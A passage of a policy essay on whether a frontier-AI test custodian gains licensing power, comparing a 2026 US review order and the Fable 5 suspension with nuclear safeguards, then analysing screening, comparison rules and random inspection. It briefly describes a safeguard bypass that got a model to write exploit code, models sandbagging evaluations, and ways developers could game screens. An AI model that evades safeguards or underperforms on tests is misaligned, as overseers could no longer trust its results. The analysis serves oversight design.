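Suppose a custodian does test every frontier model. Step 5 says that it then has de facto jurisdiction over the whole field, whatever its statute says. "Jurisdiction" is too loose a word to check against real cases, but it can be split into five powers over a developer:

- submission: the custodian can require the developer to hand over a model for testing;
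- disclosure: it can see confidential information, such as training logs and plans for unreleased products;
- delay: it can hold up a release;
- refusal: it can forbid a release, or take a model off the market;
- conditions: it can allow a release on terms, such as extra safeguards or a short list of approved customers.

An inspector cannot work without submission and disclosure. Step 5 is true only if something brings delay, refusal or conditions along with them.

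The American handling of frontier AI in 2026 and the international control of nuclear energy each started from a short list of dangers but turned out differently.

### What Executive Order 14409 offers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The order sets up reviews for one dangerous capability, which it calls advanced cyber capabilities. It requires several departments to write a classified test and decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, designates the models after consulting other officials.

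Developers who chose to take part could ask whether a model still in development was covered. They could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that get a model early to strengthen critical infrastructure. They could also help the government choose those partners.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in these provisions authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models. On paper, the government gained disclosure with the developer's consent and none of the other four powers. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the disclaimer gave up little, because the president could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute and the courts would have stopped him if he had tried.

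### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including foreign employees of Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

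The department used export controls, the rules on which technology may go to foreigners. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described this as the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model. The briefing warned that a company could break the rules if its own software sent a foreign employee's request to a controlled model.

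Anthropic and the government gave different accounts of the reason. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details. It said officials had told the company verbally about a narrow way round Fable 5's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The government published much less. According to *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's AI policy, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly acted when he learned that users could get round the safeguards. Officials also feared that military intelligence services in China or Russia would use the models.

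Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the affair to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it, and the government has published no evidence against it.

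The result matters only if the law compares a model with its rivals. The 2024 Senate bill compared a model with what people could do without any covered model, so help from GPT-5.5 would probably not have counted in Anthropic's favour, though help from Haiku 4.5 might have. The June directive set no baseline for comparison.

Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry, because every company's safeguards have narrow gaps. As in step 3, no developer can prove that its safeguards will hold against every possible prompt. An official who demands such proof can refuse any model, even if the list of dangers is short.

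Commerce restored selected organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Lutnick wrote that his side had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

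Anthropic says it offered government partners earlier access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered staff and computing power for the tests. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so a remedy aimed at hacking affected programmers who had nothing to do with hacking.

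The government therefore used the power to refuse, and obtained conditions, ten days after an order that disclaimed licensing. But neither power came from inspection. Government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and the release went ahead. The information that prompted the directive came from another company. The legal power to restrict exports was older than the order, and the review framework did not exist yet. If anything, the influence ran the other way, because the government obtained a promise of earlier and fuller inspection just after showing it could take a model off the market.

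### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day Commerce partly relented on Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, without a government directive. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company as saying that it did so at the government's request and had shared the list of participants with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change "bad news". Semafor reported that the White House had asked for a release limited to users it approved. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

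In July, the government's role extended to the partner programmes. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists now needed government approval. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) counts roughly 100 organisations with access and finds no published criteria for choosing them.

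On 4 August, officials showed a handful of companies the framework that the order had called for. They did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on people briefed at the meetings, describes several differences from the order:

| | Order, June | Framework, August, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Advanced cyber capabilities | "National security risks", not clearly defined |
| Models | Those above a classified threshold | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities, also not clearly defined; open models excluded |
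| Who reviews | NSA director designates | Various officials instead of a single office |
| During the 30 days | Protection against leaks and misuse of secrets | High-security storage, logs of access, and limits on employees' use |

If these accounts are right, the scope of review grew within two months from hacking to anything officials regard as a national security risk. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reads the limit on employees as restricting a company's use of its own model during the review. A month's wait could therefore slow the company's next model as well as delay the sale of this one.

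The framework could widen further. Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that the government might add open models later. The America First Policy Institute wants the reviews to reach undisclosed models, which only a company's own staff can use. It estimates that these were about two months ahead of public models in early 2026. One of its options would require top companies to hand over such a model, at any stage of development, as soon as it matches or beats the company's best model on the classified tests. The institute would also add biological weapons once the danger is far enough advanced. Each extension has a sensible reason, and the July incidents at OpenAI strengthen the case for looking at internal models.

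### Whether this is licensing

Critics with very different politics call it a licensing regime. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the steps together amount to one, though no single step created it. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that it was a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) claims that events proved an early prediction of such a regime correct.

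In response, the White House points to the text of its order and the word "voluntary". The companies have their own reasons to cooperate, including the government's expertise in hacking, and Anthropic has worked with federal testers for about two years. De Mooy agrees that the government has no statutory power to make companies hand over models under the order, but she thinks companies have probably worked out that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

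That calculation can be written down. Suppose that a day of delay before launch costs a developer c, and that a day of shutdown after launch costs k × c, where k is above 1 because customers have already built on the model. A review takes 30 days, a shutdown lasts S days, and taking part lowers the chance of a shutdown by q. Submitting to review pays when

30 < q × S × k.

If S is 19 days, as it was for Fable 5, and q is 0.3, a company would submit only if k is above 5.3. A company that feared a 90-day shutdown would submit if k is above about 1.1. Anthropic did not know in advance how long its models would be off the market, and neither will the next company, so the prospect of an open-ended shutdown can make a voluntary review hard to decline.

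The weak point in this account is q. Anthropic had cooperated closely with the government before the launch, yet Commerce still acted three days after it. Conner writes that the administration was punishing companies for not complying with its requests. But the stated reason for the June directive was a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody has shown that Anthropic had refused a request. The administration was also fighting Anthropic over a defence contract at the time, which makes the motive harder to judge. In OpenAI's case, the request and the concession are public, but the threat behind them is inferred.

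A more useful test is whether a developer can go ahead if the government does nothing. It must wait under a licence but not under an inspection. The order works like an inspection, since a developer that ignores it breaks no law. In practice, GPT-5.6 was handled as if it needed a licence, because its broad launch waited for approval. By this test, the charge is right about GPT-5.6 but less clearly right about the framework, whose rules for an overdue review are unknown.

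The text had still not appeared by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) wrote that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models the text covers. In early December the administration was setting dates for auditors and internal controls under its separate accord with six companies, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

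### The 1946 plan to own the dangerous part

Nuclear energy raised the same problem eighty years earlier. In early 1946, Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked a board of consultants how the world could use atomic energy without an arms race. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the board, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer contributed many of its ideas. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report came out that March.

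The board considered the obvious plan, in which countries promise not to build bombs and inspectors check, and judged it inadequate. Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. A country that enriches uranium for power stations does most of the work that a bomb requires.
2. Inspectors who find an enrichment plant therefore learn little, because they would have to establish what the country intends to do with the product.
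3. Countries would race to build such plants in case their rivals did, and would have every reason to mislead the inspectors.
4. Inspectors who only police other people's work would fall behind the science and miss new methods, and able scientists would not want the job.

The board proposed that an international authority should own the dangerous activities outright: mining uranium and thorium, producing material that could go into a bomb, and researching weapons. Countries and companies could do the rest, such as making isotopes for medicine, under licences and light supervision. This makes the inspector's job much easier. If no country may run an enrichment plant, finding one proves a violation, whatever its purpose.

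So the board started from the premise that inspection is too weak, whereas step 5 supposes that it becomes too strong. The board wanted the authority to have much more power over a few activities so that it would need less over the others. This is a reasonable answer to the objection against a narrow custodian, but it works only if the dangerous part can be separated from the rest, as a uranium mine is separate from a hospital. In a general-purpose model, the same parameters contain the ability to exploit software flaws and the ability to fix them, so an authority that owned the dangerous part would own the whole model.

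Even for atomic energy, the separation between dangerous and safe activities was imperfect. The board hoped that countries could safely run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which is mixed with material meant to make it useless for weapons, but this proved much too optimistic for plutonium. The American government presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union opposed it and governments never adopted it.

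### What the nuclear inspectors gained and did not gain

The inspection system that governments built is close to what the board had rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, and after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, most countries without nuclear weapons agreed to put all their nuclear material under its safeguards. These countries declare what they have, and inspectors count and weigh it, install seals and cameras, and compare the records. The Agency designs its checks around quantities that could make one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

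For two decades, inspectors mainly verified what countries had declared. Iraq showed the weakness of this approach. It had a safeguards agreement and admitted inspectors to its research centre at Tuwaitha. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with a United Nations mandate discovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme, part of it at Tuwaitha in buildings the regular inspectors had not visited.

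The Agency then set out to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. This meant showing that nothing had been left out, which is a claim of absence like the ones in step 3. Under its 1997 Additional Protocol, the Agency asks countries to report on mines, on the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, and on research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work. The Agency moved from declared to undeclared material for the same reason that the America First Policy Institute moved from released to undisclosed models, because the dangerous item may be one that nobody has disclosed.

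A supporter of step 5 can at least fairly claim that what the inspectors could see grew well beyond their original task because the narrower task could not deliver the assurance that governments wanted.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's other powers did not grow with its power to inspect. National regulators license reactors, and the Agency has no say in whether a country builds one. It cannot make a country accept the Additional Protocol. When it suspects a breach, its governing board can report the country to the UN Security Council, where five governments have a veto. In 1993 the Agency demanded access to two undeclared sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

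### Scoring the cases

| Power | United States, on paper | United States, in practice, June to August 2026 | International Atomic Energy Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | No, voluntary | Strong pressure | Yes, for all nuclear material, under most countries' agreements |
| Disclosure | Yes, if the developer agrees | Yes, and growing | Yes, and wider since 1997 where a country accepts the protocol |
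| Delay | No | Yes, about two weeks for the broad launch of GPT-5.6 | No |
| Refusal | No | Yes, 19 days for Fable 5, through export controls | No, but it can report a country to the Security Council |
| Conditions | No | Yes, new safeguards and limited lists of users | Only on projects that it assists itself |

Delay, refusal and conditions appeared within weeks in the American case but have not appeared in the other in almost seventy years. Inspection alone therefore does not produce them, so step 5 is false as a general rule, and something else must have caused them in the American case.

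Part of the explanation is who holds the other legal tools. The officials who wanted to test models belong to the executive branch, which also controls exports and signs defence contracts. The Agency's inspectors do not have similar powers, because its members kept the power to punish for themselves. The members also wrote limits into the agreements, which require inspectors to protect commercial secrets and not to hamper a country's economic development.

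Another part of the explanation is that each country had, or soon set up, its own regulator to license nuclear reactors, so nobody needed the inspectors to decide whether a reactor should run. No American agency licenses frontier models, and when officials became alarmed about one, they used whatever power was most readily available.

The comparison with the Agency is only partly reassuring. A custodian set up by statute inside one country would be more like the American case than the nuclear one, because its findings would go to a government that can act on them the same day. Inspection can also gain force through third parties. Since 1992, the main exporters of nuclear technology have generally refused to supply countries that do not accept full safeguards, so a country outside the system can find it hard to buy a reactor even though the Agency itself refuses nothing.

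Something similar may be starting in AI. Makers of open-weight models told Nolan that being excluded from the framework might hurt them by pushing customers toward closed models that seem "government-approved". If banks and hospitals begin to insist on reviewed models, the voluntary review becomes a condition of doing business with them, even if no official has refused anyone.

### The objection that licensing concentrates power

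Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made the best-known argument that such powers are dangerous in themselves. His July 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* replied to Anderljung and colleagues. He argued that a model is a general-purpose tool, so its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A rule that demands such a guarantee would therefore keep the full model from the public, while the companies that trained it and the governments that supervise them would still have it. If AI is as powerful as the regulators believe, those few would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, and rivals would have strong reasons to steal the models or seize control of them. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and keep development open, so that many people could build defences.

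Some of this resembles the situation in 2026. A company's employees use models that the public has not heard of, and an unpublished process decides who outside gets early access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the question of access as moving quietly out of open politics. Conner gives the hypothetical example of an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. No such case is known, but no published rule would prevent it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues more generally that a government standing between a company and its revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety.

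Howard's argument has three weaknesses when used against a narrow custodian. The first is that power was already concentrated. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to chosen partners in April, before there was an order or a framework, and few companies could afford to train such a model. Without a custodian, the company's executives decide who gets it, and they answer to fewer people than a government does.

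His objection is also aimed at the powers to refuse and to impose conditions. A custodian that can only require submission and disclosure takes no model away from the public, and it slightly reduces insiders' advantage because somebody outside the company learns what the company has. The American case shows how hard it can be to stop there, but that difficulty came from export controls and an executive with few written limits, and a legislature could change both.

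Regulating uses is also weak where he most needs it to work. The threat of punishment deters a company from selling a fraudulent product, but it does much less to deter someone who intends to release a pathogen, and punishment comes too late for the victims.

Anderljung and colleagues had expected the mandate to expand gradually and wanted the criteria set in statute. The events of 2026 suggest that the procedure should be in statute too. De Mooy proposes a maximum length for reviews, with release as the default when the time runs out. Officials who wanted to hold a model longer would have to name the law that lets them and state their grounds. A review could end only in one of a few listed outcomes, each with written reasons, and the developer could appeal to another authority. Anthropic asked for much the same on the day it lost Fable 5, accepting that the government should be able to block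 unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

A default of release is riskier for open weights because nobody can recall them. A legislature that wants the default to apply to open weights therefore has to make sure that the custodian can finish its tests on time.

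## Full tests only for models that a cheap screen flags

Even if a custodian cannot safely ignore any frontier model, it doesn't have to give each one weeks of expert attention. It could screen every model with a quick test and fully evaluate only those it flags. Developers already do this with their own models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they usually skip full assessment of a model that they expect to stay well below the frontier on broad measures, and they treat the early check as enough evidence of lower risk.

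### What a screen can measure

| Screen | What it measures | What the custodian needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | One number from the developer | Better methods, fine-tuning, heavy computing at use |
| General benchmarks | Knowledge, reasoning, programming | Scores, or access to the model | A model that is ordinary except in one dangerous field |
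| Short domain tests | Basic knowledge and skills in biology, chemistry or hacking | Access to a version that does not refuse | Abilities that appear only in long tasks |
| Comparison with a cleared model | Whether the new model beats the old one on such tests | Scores and design details for both | Whatever the full test of the old model missed |

Compute is the easiest screen to apply because the developer knows it before the run begins. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the senators' figure. Compute has become a weak predictor of danger near the frontier, but it still separates frontier models from the thousands of small ones that nobody needs to examine.

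General benchmarks include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. For dangerous domains, developers use tests such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, whose questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would want. The Forum notes that developers may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first scores come near a level of concern. Developers also have to check whether low scores are due to "sandbagging", deliberate underperformance by the model.

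Each model needs more than one screen. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, calls for light tests at every doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, and before the model gets new tools or new groups of internal users. A model whose effective compute grew sixteenfold would go through four screens under the first rule alone.

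### The comparison rule

Under a comparison rule, a model needs no full test if it is no more capable, in the relevant respects, than one that has already passed. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) contains the most detailed version. Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

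The rule starts from a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

- The developer put it on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or has since completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result and reported it to the EU's AI Office.
- The developer signing the Code knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards.
- Nobody has other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

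A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if:

1. the developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question;
2. its scores on light, state-of-the-art benchmarks are all equal to or below the reference model's, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk;
3. the developer knows of no difference in architecture, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by much.

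The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model could avoid full scrutiny for biology and still need it for hacking. Comparing risks separately suits an authority with a narrow mandate.

The second condition is a screen in the ordinary sense. The first and third cover what benchmarks don't measure, but they depend on what the developer foresees and knows. A developer that hopes for an exemption has little reason to investigate thoroughly.

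The exemption mainly covers outside scrutiny. A developer with a qualifying model does not have to hire independent evaluators, give outside researchers free access or publish a summary of its report. METR's draft also drops the full reassessment every six months. The developer still runs its own evaluations. Because a custodian's test is an outside check, the Code is a fair precedent for letting the custodian skip it, but not for letting the developer stop testing.

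A custodian that copied the rule would have to fix several weaknesses. An older model can serve as the reference even if it never went through the Code's full assessment. Benchmarks also have ceilings. If the reference model scores 97% and the new one 98%, the scores satisfy the second condition even though the new model may be far better at tasks harder than those in the benchmark.

The wording of the second condition varies between copies. The official PDF requires "relevant" benchmarks, while Zacherl's (2025) unofficial web edition, *Code of Practice*, and the text in *AI Act Documents* require benchmarks that measure both general abilities and abilities specific to the risk. According to Zacherl's site, the PDF takes precedence wherever they differ. The longer wording is the better one for a custodian to adopt, because under the shorter one a developer could argue that general benchmarks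 are relevant enough.

When a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months under the Code to find another or complete the steps it skipped. That may be tolerable for paperwork, but it is a long time to leave the dependent models on sale if the reference model was found to help with a pathogen. A custodian could shorten the period and re-screen those models first.

Small gains can also accumulate. If each new model may score up to 2 points above its reference and then serve as the next reference, the tenth model could score 18 points above the first. Requiring a full test of every reference model would prevent this. Another way is to fix the baseline, as OpenAI's policy does. Its "High" threshold in biology, as quoted by METR, is based on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, so later models cannot shift the comparison.

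The Code also uses a comparison to decide which models its security duties cover. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model, whether or not that open-weight model is safe. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one anyone can download, but the exemption doesn't show that the weaker model is harmless.

### How developers use comparisons

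*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus is safe, it can rely on that result for Sonnet, as long as Sonnet has similar safeguards. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it cleared Sonnet 5.5.

A rule like G42's, which compares a model with another company's on public benchmarks, might not meet the Code's test for a reference model, because the developer must have sufficient visibility into the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes a developer has that visibility if it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. Companies rarely have that much access to a rival's model, so they would have to show that what they know is enough. A custodian could make the comparison itself, but it would probably need confidential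 details of both models.

The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways a new model can pass by comparison. It can be weaker than a model that was safe without safeguards, or it can be about as capable as a model that was safe with safeguards, if it will have the same ones. Only the first works for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards.

### Where general ability is a poor guide

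A screen based on general benchmarks assumes that dangerous capability rises with general capability. It requires only that if model B scores no higher than model A on those benchmarks, B is also no better than A at the dangerous task. This is less demanding than forecasting B's score on that task.

The Forum recommends benchmarks of reasoning, scientific understanding and problem-solving because they correlate strongly with performance in specialised fields. This guidance comes from companies describing their own practice and includes no figures, and the evidence on forecasting was mixed. Cyber ability jumped in spring 2026 while the index of general ability stayed on trend. Among Anthropic's models, the small Haiku 5.5 beat two larger ones on part of a biology test.

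The assumption is weakest for specialised models. A model trained on DNA and protein sequences may be useless at general questions and still help to design a pathogen. The senators' 2024 framework covered models intended for bioengineering only if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would not have covered a biological model trained with a hundredth of that.

Unusual training data causes a similar problem. One safeguard in METR's draft is to filter hazardous chemical and biological material out of the training data. If a developer filtered the data for a cleared model but not for the next one, the two could have identical general scores even though the second contains much more information about weapons. The Code's third condition would probably cover this as a difference in safeguards, if the developer disclosed it.

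Developers can also tune a model for one domain. Reinforcement learning on hacking tasks may substantially improve a model's cyber ability while barely raising its general scores. Tools and new kinds of input have similar effects. The Forum thinks a new modality that helps people with laboratory work, such as the ability to interpret images, could justify a thorough assessment of a model below the frontier, whereas basic computer use might not.

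A screen also tests models one at a time. The Forum points out that an attacker could combine a model good at ideas with another good at carrying them out. Both could pass the screen, and comparing either one with a single cleared model would not reveal what they can do together.

Short tests in each dangerous domain screen specialised and tuned models better than general benchmarks do. A sensible authority would flag any model that scores too high on either, and would give biological models a full test whatever their scores.

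### Two hundred models and five dangerous ones

Suppose developers produce 200 models a year, of which 5 are dangerous. A screen's catch rate, c, is the share of dangerous models that it flags, and its false-flag rate, f, is the share of harmless models that it flags.

- Full tests a year = (c × 5) + (f × 195)
- Dangerous models missed a year = (1 − c) × 5

With a catch rate of 95% and a false-flag rate of 10%, the custodian fully tests about 24 models a year, of which 4.75 are flagged correctly and 19.5 are flagged in error. It misses 0.25 dangerous models a year, or one every four years on average. Twenty-four full tests is within the US centre's estimated pace of 17 to 30 evaluations a year, although that count excludes re-tests.

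| Catch rate | Full tests a year | Dangerous models missed a year | Average time between misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 24.5 | 0.05 | 20 years |
| 95% | 24.3 | 0.25 | 4 years |
| 90% | 24.0 | 0.5 | 2 years |
| 80% | 23.5 | 1 | 1 year |
| 50% | 22.0 | 2.5 | 5 months |

The number of full tests hardly changes as the screen gets worse, and four of every five models tested would be harmless whether the screen was excellent or very bad. The custodian therefore couldn't tell from its workload that its screen was bad.

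The false-flag rate determines how many full tests are needed. Doubling it to 20% raises the number to about 44. A stricter cut-off catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones. The Forum reports that developers may prefer to flag too many, since missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

The catch rate is also hard to measure. Suppose the custodian knows of 20 dangerous models and the screen flagged all of them. By the formula for a run of failures, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. At five dangerous models a year, that is one missed model about every 17 months. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the custodian would need 59 dangerous models and no misses. That would take 12 years, and the models and the screen would both have changed many times by then.

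The custodian could speed this up by making test cases, for example by fine-tuning models for dangerous tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and checking whether the screen flags them. But it would then have to guard those models, and they might not resemble the dangerous models that developers build by accident.

The screen is unlikely to miss every kind of dangerous model equally often. If one of the five dangerous models each year is a biological model that general benchmarks never flag, and the screen still catches 95% of the other four, it misses 1.2 dangerous models a year instead of 0.25. Its overall catch rate falls from 95% to 76%.

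### Whether light contact is still inspection

The screen has to cover all 200 models, so step 4 still holds in a weaker form. The custodian must examine every model, though not every one thoroughly.

The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most full evaluations, while automated comparisons take days. If a screen takes 2 days, the custodian spends 400 days a year screening all 200 models and 480 on full tests of those flagged. The total of 880 days is 78% less than the 4,000 needed to fully test every model, though screening accounts for almost half of the 880.

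Whether screening differs in kind from inspecting everything depends partly on what the developer must hand over. A compute threshold requires one number, and published benchmark scores require nothing confidential. A short domain test requires access to a version of the model without refusals, so the developer is already submitting the model for inspection. The comparison rule saves the most testing but requires the most disclosure, because the custodian needs to know about architecture, training and safeguards to confirm that the two models differ in no important way.

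Whether a developer must wait for permission matters more than how thorough the testing is. If a developer may proceed unless the screen flags its model, the screen is a kind of notice. If it must wait for a pass, all 200 models need a licence, even if the custodian grants most of them within two days, and an official who wanted to put pressure on a company could delay its result.

The custodian can also widen its reach by making the cut-off stricter. If that raised the false-flag rate from 10% to 50%, about 102 of the 200 models would go to full testing with no change in the list of dangerous capabilities. A statute could prevent this by setting the cut-off, or by limiting the share of models that the custodian may flag without the legislature's approval.

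### Published and secret screens

Developers can use a published screen to check their own models and plan releases, but they can also use it to stay just under the line. Developers who want to impress customers have a reason to raise their benchmark scores by training on the questions, while a developer who wants to avoid a full test has a reason to lower them. It could train the model to fail the known questions while keeping the underlying ability, or run the screen with weak prompts or with the model's refusals left on. If the screen is a compute threshold, the developer could stop the main training run just below it and make up the difference with fine-tuning.

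Under the comparison rule, a developer benefits when the *reference* model scores high. It could raise that score by training the reference model on the test questions, or by testing it with better prompts and tools than the new model. The Forum advises developers to use the same prompting for both models and to check the training data for test questions. This addresses both methods if somebody verifies that the developer follows the advice.

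Unexpectedly low scores should also raise a flag. The Forum suggests further testing when early scores are surprisingly low, since the cause may be a faulty set-up or a model that is underperforming on purpose. A custodian that looks only for high scores would exempt such a model from full tests.

Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train a model to fail them, but it doesn't stop a developer from trying repeatedly. If a screen catches a dangerous model 95% of the time and the developer submits ten slightly different versions, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes, assuming the results are independent. The custodian would have to treat a flag on one version as a flag on the whole family of models.

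Secrecy also protects a custodian that makes mistakes or plays favourites. If the cut-off is secret too, a developer has little basis for contesting a flag, and outsiders cannot tell whether the custodian applies the same standard to companies the government dislikes. The classified test under the US executive order has this problem.

A custodian can keep the current questions secret while publishing the method, the cut-off and all retired questions. It can also publish how many models it flagged from each developer and how many of those turned out to be dangerous. If most flagged models came from one company and nearly all of them proved harmless, outsiders would have reason to ask why.

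## Random inspection of a sample of runs

The authority could thoroughly test a random sample of frontier runs and leave the rest untested, much as tax agencies audit only some returns. The added risk, compared with screening every model, depends on how many of the runs are dangerous.

### The chance of finding at least one

Suppose developers carry out N frontier runs in a year, d of them produce a dangerous model, and the custodian inspects n. C(N, n) is the number of different ways to choose n runs from N. A sample misses every dangerous run only if all n come from the N − d harmless ones, and there are C(N − d, n) such samples. So the chance of finding at least one dangerous run is

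1 − C(N − d, n) ÷ C(N, n).

If 5 of 40 runs are dangerous, inspecting 14 at random gives a 90% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one is dangerous, the chance is the number of inspections divided by the number of runs, so a 90% chance takes 36 inspections.

| Dangerous runs among 40 | Inspections for a 90% chance | Inspections for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 40 |
| 2 | 27 | 36 |
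| 3 | 21 | 31 |
| 5 | 14 | 23 |
| 10 | 8 | 13 |

Even the US centre could probably manage 14 inspections a year. But finding at least one dangerous run is a weak goal. On average, a sample of 14 includes 1.75 of the five dangerous runs and misses more than three, and the chance of catching all five is about 0.3%. One discovery helps a lot if all five runs belong to a developer that has been skipping precautions, because the custodian can then open that developer's other runs. If five developers each made a dangerous model by accident, finding one reveals little about the other four.

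Sampling also works better against a developer that keeps breaking the same rule. If each run has a 35% chance of inspection (14 in 40), the custodian has a 73% chance of catching the developer within three runs and a 92% chance within six, though the harm may occur before the sixth run.

These figures assume that an inspection always recognises a dangerous model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a data protection example in which an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a faulty one 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is 0.8 × 8 ÷ 20, or 32%, in one audit and 69% over three yearly audits. An 80% detection rate would also cut a dangerous run's chance of discovery from 35% to 28%, which is a reason to fund better tests before more tests.

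Random inspection therefore saves much effort when violations are common or repeated. If missing even one violation is unacceptable, the custodian has to inspect nearly every run, so step 4 holds.

### What a developer can expect to lose

The threat of inspection can also prevent violations. A developer that weighs costs and benefits will follow the rules if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance of inspection, F the penalty and G the gain from cheating.

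The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum fine is 600 million. If the custodian inspects 35% of runs, a firm that cheats on one run should expect to lose 210 million.

That is less than four days' turnover. Turnover is not profit, but a developer that could beat a rival to market by several weeks might still find cheating worthwhile. To deter a gain of 1 billion euros at the same inspection rate, the fine would have to be about 2.9 billion, or 14% of turnover. Even inspecting every run wouldn't deter that gain on its own, because the maximum fine is smaller.

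*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* counts the firm's other losses from being caught as well as the penalty. If exposure also cost the firm 1 billion euros in lost customers, its expected loss would rise to 560 million. A start-up with plenty of investors' money and few sales has less to lose. Its fine might be capped at the minimum ceiling of 15 million. At a 35% inspection rate, that is an expected loss of about 5 million, which the start-up could treat as a business expense.

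### When the inspector and the developer respond to each other

So far the inspection rate has been fixed, but a custodian may inspect less when it trusts developers, and developers may notice. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks that somebody obeys a rule they have an incentive to break (von Stengel, 2014). *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and surveys later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring.

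In a simple version, an inspection costs the custodian c, and a violation it fails to inspect does harm H.

1. If the custodian inspects more often than G ÷ F, cheating doesn't pay and the developer complies.
2. If the developer always complies, inspections are a waste of money and the custodian cuts back.
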